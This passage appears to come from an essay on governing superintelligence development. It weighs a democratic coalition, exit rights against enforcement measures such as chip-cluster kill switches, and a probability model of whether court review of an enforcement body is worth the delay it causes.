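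Forethought also favours a coalition of democracies, in which other governments could resist one that turned authoritarian. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join such a project. Each member would have a fixed number of votes, weighted so that small countries did not get far more votes per person than the United States. But this plan would exclude China, which might then attack the project. Forethought recognises that danger and wants to offer outsiders major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. Outsiders would find it hard to believe those assurances from a coalition that expected to become much stronger than everyone else.

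The right to leave conflicts most sharply with enforcement. A coalition that members can never leave could become tyrannical, but if they can leave freely, they could race to build superintelligence. Under MIRI's November agreement, countries that leave must give up their large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues suggest several stronger barriers, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or moving key infrastructure to other countries that could confiscate it. Either would discourage a country from leaving to build a superintelligence, but would also discourage it from leaving a coalition that had become oppressive.

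### Paying for safeguards with time

Suppose that powerful insiders have a 1 per cent chance each year of capturing an enforcement body, and that a month of court review before every action would halve that chance. Over 20 years, the review would cut the chance of capture from 18 to just under 10 per cent. But suppose also that two forbidden projects appear in that time, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of finishing during the month of review. The chance that at least one finishes is then 19 per cent. If capture and a finished project are equally bad, the review does more harm than good.

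Most of this problem would go away if the body could pause a suspected project at once and the court reviewed the pause within days, compensating the owner if it was unjustified. Irreversible actions, such as destroying chips or launching a military strike, would need wider approval beforehand unless a project was about to finish. The body should also need prior approval to train a more capable AI of its own, because a court that ruled against it afterwards might be unable to enforce the judgment.
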